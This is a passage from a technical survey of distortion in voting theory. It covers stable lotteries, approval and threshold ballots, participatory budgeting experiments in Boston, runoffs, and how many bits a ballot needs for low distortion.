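**Stable committees.** A committee of k alternatives is stable if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than n/k of the n voters prefer that alternative to every member of the committee. For example, suppose k = 2 and there are four voters. Two rank a first, one ranks b first, one ranks c first, and nobody ranks d first. The committee {a, b} is stable, because only the voter who ranks c first can prefer c or d to both members, and 1 is less than 4/2. The committee {b, c} is not stable, because two voters prefer a to both members.

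**Stable lotteries.** For some rankings no stable committee exists, but Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that a stable lottery always exists. A stable lottery is a probability distribution over committees X for which the expected value of V(a, X) is less than n/k for every alternative a.

The proof treats the problem as a game between two players. The first chooses a lottery over committees, and the second chooses an alternative a and receives V(a, X). A stable lottery is a choice that keeps the second player's expected payoff below n/k. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in such a game it makes no difference who commits first, provided that both players may randomise. It is therefore enough to let the second player announce a lottery y over alternatives and to find a good reply:

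1. The first player draws k alternatives independently from y. If some of them coincide, arbitrary further alternatives fill the empty places.
2. The second player's alternative is one more independent draw from y.
3. For any voter, the k + 1 draws are interchangeable, so the chance that the voter strictly prefers the second player's draw to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1). Extra committee members can only lower it.
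4. Adding over voters, the expected payoff is at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k.

The gap between n/(k + 1) and n/k also makes the lottery easier to compute, because an algorithm that solves the game only approximately still finds an exactly stable lottery in expected polynomial time.

The rule sets k = √m, assuming for simplicity that this is a whole number. With probability 1/2, it draws a committee from the stable lottery and elects one of its members at random. Otherwise, it elects one of the m alternatives uniformly at random. In the example with four voters, the committee {a, b} gives a and b probability 3/8 each and c and d probability 1/8 each. The committee {a, c} is also stable, so the rule allows different outcomes for the same ballots, all with the same guarantee.

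The proof of the bound works for all balanced utilities, meaning that no utility exceeds 1 and each voter's utilities sum to at least 1. Let a be the best alternative and OPT its welfare.

The first step compares the welfare of a with the total welfare of the members of a committee X. If a voter ranks some member above a, or if a is itself a member, that voter gets at least as much value from the members combined as from a. Only the V(a, X) voters who prefer a to every member can get less, and each of them gets at most 1 less. So the members' total welfare is at least OPT − V(a, X).

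Next, take the average over the stable lottery. The expected total is more than OPT − n/√m. The committee half of the rule elects one of √m members at random, so its expected welfare A satisfies

√m × A ≥ OPT − n/√m.

The uniform half has expected welfare B of at least n/m, because each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. So n/√m is at most √m × B, and substituting this gives OPT ≤ √m × (A + B). The rule's welfare is (A + B)/2, which is at least OPT/(2√m), so the distortion is at most 2√m.

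The committee size of √m comes from the same calculation. With committees of size k and the best mixture of the two halves, the bound is k + m/k, which is smallest at k = √m. A small committee leaves many voters unrepresented, while a large one gives each member too little probability.

The proof uses each assumption about balanced utilities once. The cap of 1 limits what an unrepresented voter can lose, and the minimum total of 1 guarantees some welfare when the rule picks a candidate uniformly at random, which it does half the time. Unit-sum, unit-range and approval utilities are all balanced, so the rule's guarantee holds for all three, whereas the harmonic rule's guarantee depends on which one is used.

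Jiang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there is always a single committee X for which V(a, X) is less than 16n/k for every a outside X. Using this committee instead of the stable lottery keeps the distortion at O(√m), though with a much worse constant, and makes the rule easier to explain because voters can see one fixed shortlist.

### Why no lottery beats √m

For unit-sum utilities, suppose √m alternatives share the first places equally. Any lottery gives at least one of them, z, a probability of at most 1/√m. The voters who rank z first may value only z, and all other voters may value every alternative equally. The welfare of z is then more than n/√m, while that of every other alternative is less than n/m. The lottery's expected welfare is at most about 2n/m, so the distortion is at least √m/2, and the Stable Lottery Rule is within a factor of 4 of the best possible. Ebadian and colleagues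 attribute the √m/2 bound to Boutilier and colleagues, whose paper states it as √m/3.

This election does not work for approval utilities, because indifferent voters would approve everything and the lottery would do well. Ebadian and colleagues therefore use an election in which each of n voters has a different first choice. The voters form √n groups, and each group shares a different second choice, so there are m = n + √n alternatives. Any lottery gives at least one of these second choices, z, a probability of at most 1/√n. The voters who rank z second may approve their top two alternatives, while all other voters may approve only their first.

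Then z has √n approvals, and every other alternative has at most 1. The lottery's welfare is less than 2, because z contributes one unit and the other alternatives together contribute at most one. The distortion is therefore more than √n/2, which grows like √m. With 100 voters and 110 alternatives, the distortion is at least 5.2, and the Stable Lottery Rule guarantees a distortion of at most 21.

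This lower bound also applies to unit-range utilities, because approval utilities are unit-range. The two classes have the same worst cases, and the proof by Ebadian and colleagues also shows what the worst approvals look like. If a is the best alternative, then in the worst case a voter who ranks a first approves only a. Any other voter approves either only their first choice or everything from the top of the ballot down to a.

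### Two alternatives

With two alternatives, the rankings reduce to one number, the share s of voters who prefer a to b. Ebadian and colleagues find the best lottery for every s.

Under unit-range utilities, where only the highest utility is fixed at 1, it is optimal to elect a with probability s, as random dictatorship does. Its distortion is 1/(1 − s + s²), which is largest, at 4/3, when voters are evenly split.

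Under unit-sum utilities, the best lottery elects a with probability s(2 − s)/(1 + 2s(1 − s)) and has distortion 1 + 2s(1 − s). The distortion is again largest in an even split, where it is 3/2. This lottery is closer to a coin flip than the best one under unit-range. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a, it elects a with probability 0.57 and has distortion 1.48, whereas electing a outright would have distortion 2.33.

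The value 4/3 depends on the definition of unit-range. If each voter's lowest utility must also be 0, every voter values one of the two alternatives at 1 and the other at 0. The majority winner then always has the highest total utility, so the distortion is 1.

### The best lottery for a given election

A worst-case bound covers all possible rankings, but a group that has already voted can look for the best lottery for its own ballots. For unit-sum utilities, it can use the smaller linear program in the 2026 paper by Ebadian and colleagues.

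It relies on the fact that, in the worst case, each voter values their top r alternatives at 1/r each. Suppose we want to know whether a lottery p has distortion at most d. Multiply each probability by d and call the results q, so that the q values add up to d. For an alternative a, a voter with a given r adds

(1/r) × ([1 if a is in the top r, otherwise 0] − [sum of q over the top r])

to the difference between a's welfare and d times the lottery's welfare. The distortion is at most d if, for every a, the largest such amounts for all voters add up to no more than 0. Every condition is linear in q, so a linear program can minimise the total of q, which is the distortion. Dividing q by that total gives the lottery.

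In the three-voter election with rankings abc, bac and acb, the solution is q = 10/11 for a, 7/11 for b and 0 for c, which adds up to 17/11. For alternative a, the first and third voters each contribute at most 1 − 10/11 = 1/11, with r = 1, and the second contributes at most −2/11, with r = 3. These contributions sum to 0, as do those for b, so neither a smaller d nor a shift of probability between a and b would satisfy both conditions.

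Ebadian and colleagues store running totals and running maxima for each ballot, which avoids a separate condition for each voter, alternative and value of r. They tested the program on 7,742 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Its median running time was 0.84 seconds, against 51.63 seconds for the program of Boutilier and colleagues, and it finished 99 per cent of cases within a minute. If a group prefers another lottery, a separate algorithm calculates that lottery's exact distortion in time of order nm log(nm).

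The optimal lottery for each set of ballots is at least as good as the Stable Lottery Rule's, so it has the same 2√m guarantee without using committees. It's the better choice for unit-sum utilities if voters accept an outcome computed by an optimisation program.

### Exact distortion for up to five alternatives

The general bounds are weak for small elections. With four alternatives, the Stable Lottery Rule's guarantee of 2√4 = 4 is no better than that of picking uniformly at random. The 2026 paper therefore calculates exact unit-sum distortions for rules that pick an alternative with probability proportional to its points. It describes the worst case by the share of voters of each type, where a type is a ranking together with a value of r, and shows that 2^m − 2 types are enough. The resulting optimisation problem is not convex, so it is slow to solve, and the calculations stop at five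 alternatives.

| Rule | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lottery, lower bound | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best random scoring rule | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic points, no uniform half | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Harmonic rule with uniform half | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
| Borda points, random | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
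| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

The uniform half of the harmonic rule improves its growth rate for large m but increases its distortion for every m in the table. If two voters both prefer a to b, the rule still elects b with probability 5/12, and its distortion can be 12/7, or 1.714. With harmonic points alone, b is elected with probability 1/3. Ebadian and colleagues conclude that harmonic points without the uniform half are the best of the familiar rules for three to five alternatives. For two alternatives, random dictatorship and random Borda, which are the same rule in that case, do slightly better.

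The best random scoring rule improves on all of them. For five alternatives, it picks a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice with probability 0.66, the second with 0.21, the third with 0.09 and the fourth with 0.04. Its distortion is within 8 per cent of the lower bound for any lottery. That bound comes from a search over possible elections that may have missed the worst one, so the true gap could be smaller.

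Deterministic scoring rules have much higher distortion than random ones. With five alternatives, the best deterministic rule found has more than four times the distortion of the best random scoring rule. Plurality is the best deterministic scoring rule for three alternatives, but not for four or five. Its distortion is 9 for four alternatives and 13.5 for five, and rules that also give points to lower positions reduce this to 8.333 and 11.418. Using voters' lower choices therefore helps to choose a single winner, but it cannot change the growth rate of distortion.

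The table also suggests how far the general bounds are from the truth. For large m, the best distortion is known only to lie between √m/2 and 2√m. In 2024 Ebadian and colleagues noted that it is 1.06 × √m for two alternatives and wondered whether the true constant is close to that. For three to five alternatives, later figures put it between 1.03 and 1.11 times √m. These figures are consistent with a constant near 1.06, but five alternatives are too few to show how the constant behaves as m grows.

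The last table gives the distortion of each rule by utility class. The unit-range class requires only that each voter's highest utility be 1, and approval utilities give the same distortion values as this class.

| Rule | Unit-sum | Unit-range and approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Single winner** | | |
| Plurality | m²/2 + 1 | m |
| Copeland, Borda | unbounded | unbounded |
| Best possible | Θ(m²) | Θ(m), between m − 1 and m |
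| **Lottery** | | |
| Uniform, ignoring the ballots | Θ(m) | Θ(m) |
| Random dictatorship | Θ(m√m) | Θ(m) |
| Harmonic rule | Θ(√(m log m)) | Θ(m^(2/3) log^(1/3) m) |
| Stable Lottery Rule | Θ(√m), at most 2√m | Θ(√m), at most 2√m |
| Best possible | Θ(√m) | Θ(√m) |
| Best possible, two alternatives | 3/2 | 4/3 |

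## Do approval ballots do better than rankings?

For a single winner, a well-designed approval ballot does much better than a ranking. Under unit-sum utilities, which this section assumes throughout, the best possible distortion falls from order m² to order m. For lotteries, it falls from order √m to roughly log m. Both improvements require the ballot to specify how much an alternative must be worth to deserve approval, which most approval ballots in use don't do.

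### Three ballots called approval

On a k-approval ballot, each voter ticks their k favourites. On a threshold approval ballot, each voter ticks every alternative worth at least a stated amount to them. On a free approval ballot, each voter ticks any alternatives they choose.

A k-approval ballot gives no information beyond what a ranking gives, since a ranking already shows the voter's top k. When a rule picks a single winner without a lottery, letting voters tick more favourites can increase distortion. With k = 1 the ballot is a plurality ballot, and the distortion is of order m². With k = 2, all voters may tick a and b. If the rule elects a, they may all value only b, so the distortion is unbounded, as it is for any larger k below m. Lotteries limit the loss, but if everyone ticks the same k alternatives, one of them has probability at most 1/k and may be the only one of any value, so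 the distortion is at least k.

A threshold ballot gives some information about strength of preference. With a threshold of 1/2, a voter with utilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) approves the first alternative and a voter with utilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) approves none, although both rank the alternatives the same way. Unlike a ranking, the ballot does not record the order within the approved set or within the rest. To give voters the unit-sum scale, Benadè and colleagues suggest asking them to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects according to how much they like them, and to select every project that would receive at least 100.

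A free approval ballot shows that a voter likes the ticked alternatives at least as much as the others, but not how much. If every voter has a cutoff of 0, they all approve everything and the ballots contain no information. A single winner may then be worthless, and no lottery can guarantee a distortion below m. If voters instead tick only their favourite, the ballots look like the one-project knapsack votes described earlier, and the distortion is again of order m. Ebadian, Latifian and Shah therefore assume a common threshold in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, and note that no desirable guarantee exists if voters' thresholds differ.

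### One stated threshold

Suppose the organiser sets the threshold at 1/m and elects the alternative with the most approvals, q of them. Every voter values some alternative at 1/m or more, so the voters cast at least n approvals in total and q is at least n/m. The winner is worth at least q/m. At most q voters approve any other alternative, and each values it at no more than 1, while the remaining voters value it below 1/m. Its welfare is therefore at most q + (n − q)/m, and dividing by q/m gives a distortion of at most

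m + n/q − 1 ≤ 2m − 1.

Ebadian and colleagues prove this bound and show that no other fixed threshold gets below m − 2 for a single winner. With ten alternatives, distortion is guaranteed to be at most 19, which no deterministic rule that uses full rankings can match. The threshold ballot is also shorter, at 10 bits (one yes-or-no answer per alternative) compared with about 22 for a ranking.

If the threshold is above 1/(m − 1), all voters may approve nothing, and the rule may then elect an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone. With ten projects, it is safe to ask voters which ones they would give at least 100 of 1,000 points, but raising the threshold to 120 removes the guarantee.

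A lottery works best with a higher threshold, 1/√m, because it can insure itself against empty ballots. With probability 1/2 it elects the most approved alternative, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. If the most approved alternative has q approvals, the lottery is worth at least

1/2 × (q/√m + n/m) = (q + n/√m)/(2√m),

while no alternative is worth more than q + n/√m. The distortion is therefore at most 2√m. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, prove this as a special case of a more general result. The Stable Lottery Rule has the same guarantee with rankings, so one fixed threshold matches rankings for lotteries and beats them for single winners.

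Benadè and colleagues use two elections to show that no fixed threshold can achieve distortion below order √m. If the threshold is at most 1/√m, all voters may approve the same √m/2 + 1 alternatives, even though one is worth 1/2 to everybody and the others only 1/√m each. If the threshold is higher, nobody may approve anything, even though one alternative is worth 1/√m to everybody and the others about 1/m each. In both elections, the most valuable alternative can't be identified from the ballots.

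### Drawing the threshold at random

These elections depend on utilities chosen for one particular threshold. Benadè and colleagues therefore draw one threshold at random before the vote and announce it to every voter. The worst-case utilities can depend on the distribution the threshold is drawn from but not on the threshold drawn, and the distortion uses the expected welfare over the draw.

For a single winner, the organiser picks the threshold uniformly at random from 1/m, 2/m, 4/m, ..., 1/2. If m is a power of 2, there are log₂ m of these values. The rule then elects the most approved alternative with probability 1/2 and a uniformly random one otherwise.

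To see why this works, we can group voters by how much they value the best alternative, a: between 1/m and 2/m, between 2/m and 4/m, and so on. Suppose N voters are in the group that starts at ℓ.

1. If the organiser draws ℓ as the threshold, all N voters approve a.
2. The most approved alternative then has at least N approvals, each worth at least ℓ, so its welfare is at least ℓ × N.
3. The group contributes at most 2ℓ × N to the welfare of a, because utilities within a group differ by at most a factor of 2.
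4. The organiser draws ℓ with probability 1/log m. Adding over all groups, the expected welfare of the most approved alternative is at least 1/(2 log m) of what the groups contribute to a.
5. Voters who value a below 1/m add at most n/m to its welfare, and a uniformly random alternative is worth n/m on average.

The distortion is therefore at most 4 log m. The log m factor is the number of doublings between 1/m and 1, which is the number of guesses needed to match every group with a suitable threshold.

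Benadè and colleagues state the O(log m) result for a rule without the uniform half, but that rule can fail to achieve it. Suppose most voters value w at 0, two other alternatives at about 1.5/m each, and everything else just below 1/m, with the favoured pair varying evenly across voters. Slightly more than 2n/m voters value w just above 1/m and everything else just below it, and one more voter values only w. Then w has the most approvals at every threshold, but its total value is only about 2n/m², compared with about n/m for each other alternative. The rule therefore loses a factor of about m/2, which the uniform half prevents.

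Random thresholds cannot remove all the loss. Benadè and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least of order log m/log log m. They divide the range from 1/m to 1 into intervals, each spanning a factor of 2 log m. At least one interval is unlikely to contain the threshold, so the ballots will probably not distinguish between log m alternatives whose utilities lie within it.

The improvement over rankings also requires many alternatives, since the bound of 4 log m is lower than 2√m only when m exceeds 256. Both are upper bounds, so the actual losses may be smaller.

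### Four ballots for participatory budgeting

Benadè and colleagues proved their main results for participatory budgeting, where each of the m projects has a cost and the city can fund any set that fits the budget. They assume that a voter's utility for a set of projects is the sum of the voter's utilities for each one. Electing one winner is the special case in which every project costs the whole budget.

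They compare four ballots: the knapsack vote (a voter's favourite set of projects within the budget), threshold approval, a ranking by value, and a ranking by value for money (utility divided by cost). The table shows how the best possible distortion grows, first for rules that may choose a set at random and then for deterministic rules.

| Ballot | Lottery over sets | One set |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack vote | Θ(m) | between 2^m/√m and m × 2^m |
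| Ranking by value | between √m and √m log m | Θ(m²) |
| Ranking by value for money | between √m and √m log m | unbounded |
| Threshold approval, fixed threshold | at least √m | at most m², with threshold 1/m |
| Threshold approval, random threshold | between log m/log log m and log² m | – |

Benadè and colleagues leave the last cell empty because an organiser who accepts a random threshold has little reason to insist on a deterministic count.

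Knapsack votes do very badly if the rule must pick one set of projects, because there are so many possible sets. Suppose ten projects each cost a fifth of the budget, so any five fit, and voters split evenly over all 252 sets of five. Whichever set the city funds, only one voter in 252 named it, and the others may value nothing in it. For any unfunded project x, half of all voters named a set containing x, and they may value only x. The city then gets 1/126 of the welfare that x alone would have provided.

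Rankings by value for money fail for a different reason. Suppose project a costs almost nothing, every other project costs the whole budget, and all voters rank a first and b second. Whichever of the two the city funds, voters may lose almost all the utility they could have had. If it funds a, they may value a at almost 0 and b at almost 1, because a tiny utility divided by a tiny cost can still give the best ratio. If it funds b, they may value only a.

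For lotteries, both kinds of ranking achieve O(√m log m) distortion through a variant of the harmonic rule. With probability 1/2, the variant chooses uniformly at random, as the original rule does. Otherwise, it picks one of log m + 1 cost classes at random and funds a random selection from the projects in that class with the most harmonic points. The budget therefore adds little to the distortion of rankings.

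### Where the two logarithms come from

The distortion bound for threshold approval has one logarithmic factor from finding a suitable threshold, as in the single-winner case, and a second from handling costs. Approvals alone aren't enough to tell whether one expensive project is better than many cheap ones, so the rule guesses which cost class matters as well as the threshold.

Benadè and colleagues divide the range from 1/m² to 1 into 2 log m classes, each spanning a factor of 2, and use the same classes for utilities and for costs. Most of the time, the rule does the following:

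1. It picks a utility class and a cost class at random, and announces the lower end of the utility class as the threshold.
2. It considers only projects in the cost class and funds those with the most approvals, as many as are certain to fit the budget.

Costs within a class differ by at most a factor of 2, so the best affordable set contains at most twice as many projects from that class as the rule funds. Utilities within a class also differ by at most a factor of 2, so a correct guess gets at least a quarter of the best set's welfare from that pair of classes. There are (2 log m)² pairs, so this part loses a factor of 16 log² m.

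The rest of the time, the rule either funds all projects that cost at most 1/m² of the budget, which always fit within the budget together, or funds one random project. The random project makes up for ignoring utilities below 1/m², which total at most n/m even if the best set contains every project. If thresholds started at 1/m, as in the single-winner case, the ignored utilities could total almost n.

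With m projects, the combined distortion is at most 2 + 16 log² m. Funding one random project has distortion m, so this bound is better only when there are more than about 1,900 projects. The theorem shows that threshold ballots are better than rankings when m is very large, but not whether they are better for a city with ten projects.

### The Boston experiments

Benadè and colleagues also simulated elections of realistic size, using data from two participatory budgeting votes in Boston. In 2015, 2,600 voters each approved four of ten projects. In 2016, 4,430 voters cast knapsack votes on ten projects.

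The real ballots do not show utilities, so the researchers drew small groups of 5, 7 or 10 voters and generated random utilities consistent with their votes. This gave 230 utility profiles for each year. From each profile they derived the ballots voters would have cast in each of the four formats, and counted them with the deterministic and randomised rules that minimise distortion for those particular ballots. They also tested two methods that cities use, funding the projects with the most 4-approval votes or the most knapsack votes until the money runs out. They scored each method by dividing the welfare of the best affordable set of projects by the welfare the method achieved, and averaged this over the simulations.

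From best to worst, the order was:

1. Threshold approval, deterministic
2. Ranking by value for money, deterministic
3. Ranking by value, deterministic
4. Knapsack, deterministic
5. Ranking by value, randomised
6. Threshold approval, randomised
7. Ranking by value for money, randomised
8. Knapsack, the cities' method
9. Knapsack, randomised
10. 4-approval, the cities' method

The differences were statistically significant except between fourth and fifth place and between seventh and eighth. The deterministic rules lost only 2 to 3 per cent of the available welfare.

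Threshold approval did best, as the theory suggests, but much of the remaining order contradicts the worst-case table. Deterministic rules beat lotteries, and ranking by value for money came second even though its worst-case distortion is unbounded. With lotteries, ranking by value beat threshold approval. The counting rule mattered more than the ballot, since even knapsack votes did well with a deterministic rule that minimises distortion.

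Benadè and colleagues gave threshold approval an advantage in their experiment by choosing the threshold that performed best on a separate sample of votes, though they say a city could do the same in practice. The simulated voters also knew their own utilities and answered every question correctly. Benadè and colleagues leave it to experiments with human subjects to test whether real people can judge which projects deserve 100 of 1,000 points.

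The deterministic results matter most for cities, because officials told the researchers they were reluctant to use lotteries. Finding the best single set from threshold ballots or rankings by value took under five minutes for 500 voters.

### Adding a runoff

An approval vote can also select two finalists for a second round. St. Louis, Missouri, elected its mayor this way in 2021. In the first round, 44,571 voters chose which of four candidates to approve, and 58,237 voters then chose between the top two. The voters set their own approval cutoffs, so the guarantees below, which assume a common threshold, don't cover that election.

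Ebadian and colleagues prove that adding a runoff makes the worst case worse, even though it collects extra information about which finalist voters prefer. Suppose slightly fewer than half of the voters value only c, and the others value all alternatives except c equally. Then c has a total utility of about n/2, and every other alternative has about n/(2(m − 1)). But c loses every runoff because a majority prefers its opponent. The winner's total utility is therefore lower than c's by a factor of about m − 1, even if the organisers know everyone's utilities when they choose the finalists.

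If the choice of finalists is deterministic, the simplest method is to set the threshold at 1/m and send the two most approved alternatives to the runoff. This gives distortion the best possible growth rate. Suppose the less approved finalist wins. At least half of the voters prefer it to the other finalist, and each of them approves at least one alternative other than that opponent. These approvals, at least n/2 in total, fall on fewer than m alternatives. The winner has the most approvals among those alternatives, so it has at least n/(2m). Its welfare is at least n/(2m²), so the distortion is at most 2m². Every deterministic choice of finalists has distortion of at least order m², so the runoff removes the advantage of approval ballots over rankings.

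| Choice of winner or finalists | No runoff | Majority runoff | Proportional runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Θ(m) | Θ(m²) | Θ(m) |
| Randomised | Θ(√m) | Θ(m) | between m^0.6 and m |

The randomised rule for a majority runoff sends the most approved alternative to the final. Its opponent is the second most approved alternative with probability 1/2 and a random alternative otherwise. The distortion is at most 4m. In the last column, Ebadian and colleagues replace the majority vote with a lottery that elects each finalist with probability equal to its share of the runoff vote. This brings the distortion back to order m with deterministic finalists, because a finalist whom a minority strongly prefers can still win. The best growth rate with randomised finalists is unknown.

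As in Boston, methods that do badly in the worst case did well in simulations. Ebadian and colleagues generated elections with 200 voters and random utilities, and a majority runoff almost always produced higher average welfare than a proportional one. For nearly every rule, the best threshold was close to 2/m, twice the best worst-case threshold for a deterministic rule.

### Several thresholds

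A ballot can also set several thresholds and ask voters to sort the alternatives into levels, much as academic reviewers mark papers they are eager, willing or unwilling to review. Latifian and Voudouris (2024), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*, studied how to give each of n people one of n items. With t thresholds, the best possible distortion is Θ(n^(1/t)) for deterministic methods and Θ(n^(1/(t+1))) for randomised ones. With a single threshold, deterministic methods therefore achieve order n, compared with n² for rankings, and randomised methods achieve order √n, the same as for rankings.

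In 2026, Latifian and colleagues obtained the same growth rates for voting, with m in place of n. Their deterministic rule sets t thresholds at 1/δ, 1/δ² and so on down to 1/(2m). It rounds each utility down to the nearest threshold, or to 0 if it is below the lowest one, and elects the alternative with the highest total. The rule underestimates utilities above the lowest threshold by at most a factor of δ. Utilities below it add up to at most n/(2m) for any alternative, which is at most half the welfare of the best alternative. The distortion is therefore at most 2δ, which equals 2(2m)^(1/t).

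With 100 alternatives, two thresholds guarantee a distortion of at most 28.3 for a single winner, and three guarantee at most 11.7. Any deterministic rule that uses full rankings has distortion above 2,400. With m alternatives, about log m thresholds reduce the distortion to a constant, at most 8 without lotteries and 4 with them. But a ballot with that many thresholds is close to a score ballot with log m + 1 grades.

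### When utilities don't add up

The rule of Latifian and colleagues also elects committees of a fixed size. Its guarantees allow for utilities that don't add up, since two playgrounds in one neighbourhood may be worth less than twice as much as one. The same bounds hold whether a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of the utilities for its members, the utility of the best member only, the sum for the best few, or a weighted sum in which lower-valued members count for less. But finding the committee with the highest total may be computationally hard. The bounds have the best possible growth rate for committees of constant size, but for larger committees a gap remains for most of these utilities.

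Yuan and Tang (2024), in *Submodular Participatory Budgeting*, allow projects to have different costs. They assume that a project adds less value the more projects the city already funds, but always at least a share 1 − c of its value alone. For additive utilities, c is 0. Their rule draws a threshold at random and finds the affordable set with the most total approvals, so it doesn't need to guess a cost class. They state a distortion of O(log m/(1 − c)), which would remove one of the two logarithms for additive utilities.

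As stated, the rule does not achieve this, because its thresholds start at 1/m. Suppose half of the projects cost 2/m of the budget each, and every voter values each of them at just below 1/m. The other projects each cost the whole budget, and every voter puts the remaining half of their utility on one of them, with voters split evenly among these projects. No voter approves a cheap project at any threshold, so the rule funds a single expensive project worth about n/m. The cheap projects together fit the budget and are worth about n/2, so the rule loses a factor of about m/2.

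Starting the thresholds at 1/m², as Benadè and colleagues do, repairs the proof and only doubles the number of thresholds. The O(log m/(1 − c)) bound therefore holds for the modified rule, so threshold approval's bound for additive participatory budgeting has only one logarithmic factor. Neither this result nor the one for committees covers projects that are worth more together than apart, such as a bus route and the station it serves.

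## How many bits must a ballot carry for distortion to be low?

With ten alternatives, a threshold ballot is shorter than a ranking yet gives lower distortion for a single winner, so distortion depends on what the ballot asks as well as on how much information it carries. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues fix the length of the ballot and look for the question that gives the lowest distortion at that length, whether or not any election has used it. All the results below assume unit-sum utilities.

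### Ballots as partitions

A ballot with k possible answers divides all the lists of utilities a voter could have into k cells. The vote counter learns from the answer which cell contains the voter's list, but not where in the cell it is. The ballot's length is log₂ k bits, which need not be a whole number.

With two alternatives, a ranking takes 1 bit and divides the possible utilities into two cells, which meet where both alternatives are worth 1/2. Choosing a single winner from these rankings gives distortion 3. A second bit could record whether the voter values their favourite more than three times as much as the other alternative, which makes four cells of equal width. If the counter places each voter at the middle of their cell, each estimated utility is off by at most 1/8. The alternative with the higher estimated total therefore has at least 3/8 of the two alternatives' combined true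 utility, so the distortion is at most 5/3.

The table gives the lengths of some familiar ballots.

| Ballot | Possible answers | Bits, m = 10 | Bits, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | m | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Four favourites, unordered | m choose 4 | 7.7 | 21.9 |
| Threshold approval | 2^m | 10 | 100 |
| First five places, in order | m!/(m − 5)! | 14.9 | 33.1 |
| Full ranking | m! | 21.8 | 524.8 |

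The length of a full ranking grows like m log m, and that of a first choice like log m.

With m alternatives, no rule that names a single winner has bounded distortion if ballots carry fewer than log m bits. There are then fewer than m possible ballots, so among m voters who each value a different alternative and nothing else, two must cast the same ballot. If the whole electorate casts that ballot, then whichever alternative wins, everyone may value only another one. Mandal and colleagues prove that with log m bits and a single winner, no fixed question makes distortion grow more slowly than the m² of a first-choice ballot. A lottery cannot do better than order m, which it could achieve without any ballots.

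### Approximate values for the best few alternatives

A slightly longer ballot gives much lower distortion. Under Mandal and colleagues' PrefThreshold rule, each voter lists their t best alternatives in no particular order and grades each one. The lowest grade covers utilities up to 1/m², and each of the ℓ grades above it spans a factor of m^(2/ℓ). The rule credits each listed alternative with the highest utility its grade allows and each unlisted one with 0, then elects the alternative with the highest total.

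Let w be the winner, E(w) its total credit, and a any other alternative.

1. Voters who list a value it at no more than the credit they give it. Together they add at most E(w) to its welfare, since no alternative has more credit than w.
2. A voter who leaves a out values it no more than any of the t listed alternatives, so at no more than 1/t of all the credit on that ballot. The other m − 1 alternatives have at most (m − 1) × E(w) credit in total, so these voters add at most (m − 1) × E(w)/t.
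3. The credit for w exceeds its true welfare by at most a factor of m^(2/ℓ), plus at most n/m² from the lowest grade. Each voter's t favourites are worth at least t/m together, so E(w) is at least nt/m², and the lowest grade accounts for at most 1/t of it.

For t of 2 or more, the distortion is therefore at most

(m + t − 1)/(t − 1) × m^(2/ℓ),

which Mandal and colleagues state as O(m^(1 + 2/ℓ)/t). The second factor is the cost of coarse grades. It falls to 4 when ℓ = log m, so finer grades can gain little. The first factor is the cost of a short list, and it is of order m/t.

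If each voter names and grades only their favourite, the grades need to cover only utilities from 1/m to 1, because a favourite's utility is at least 1/m. With ℓ grades, the distortion is at most m^(1 + 1/ℓ). A single grade gives plurality, with a bound of m². Two grades take one more bit and lower the bound to m√m, and log m grades lower it to 2m.

For 100 alternatives and a single winner, the guarantees are as follows.

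| Ballot | Bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 6.6 | 5,001 |
| First choice, and whether it is worth more than 1/10 | 7.6 | at most 1,000 |
| First choice, with one of 7 grades | 9.5 | at most 194 |
| Best 10, each with one of 8 grades | 74 | at most 46 |
| Approval with threshold 1/100 | 100 | at most 199 |
| All 100, each with one of 8 grades | 300 | at most 3.8 |
| Full ranking | 525 | more than 2,400 |

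A ballot that names the voter's favourite alternative and grades it gives about the same distortion guarantee as a threshold ballot with ten times as many bits. Grading every alternative takes slightly more than half as many bits as ranking them all, and it reduces the worst-case distortion from the thousands to less than 4.

Grading every alternative takes O(m log log m) bits and gives constant distortion. A ranking takes about m log m bits and gives distortion of Θ(m²) if the rule picks a single winner, or Θ(√m) if it picks a lottery. Grades take fewer bits than a ranking only when there are enough alternatives. With ten alternatives, giving each one of five grades takes 23.2 bits, compared with 21.8 for a ranking, but guarantees a distortion of at most 3.6, while every deterministic rule that uses rankings has distortion of at least 20.

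The difference comes from what each ballot's bits record. If a voter gives two alternatives the same grade, ignoring their order loses at most the grade's width in value. A ranking always records that order, even between two alternatives worth almost nothing to the voter, but never how far apart they are.

Mandal and colleagues also claim an advantage over threshold approval. With t = m/√(log m) and log m grades, PrefThreshold takes fewer than m bits for large m and has distortion O(√(log m)). Threshold approval takes m bits, and its distortion is at least of order log m/log log m even with a random threshold. The advantage is only asymptotic, because with these settings the graded ballot is shorter than m bits only when m exceeds about 2^150.

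### The shortest ballot for a given distortion

PrefThreshold can achieve distortion d with about m/d bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, because a voter needs to list only about m/d alternatives. In 2019 it was still possible that another fixed question needed only m/d² bits. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff ruled this out in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020) by proving that every fixed question needs at least order m/d bits.

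The proof uses set disjointness, a standard problem in communication theory. In this problem, t people each hold a set of m/t alternatives and must find out whether their sets are all disjoint or whether many of the sets have an alternative in common. Each person stands for n/t voters, who value every alternative in that person's set at t/m and all others at 0. If the sets are disjoint, each alternative is worth n/m in total. An alternative that belongs to all t sets is worth t times as much.

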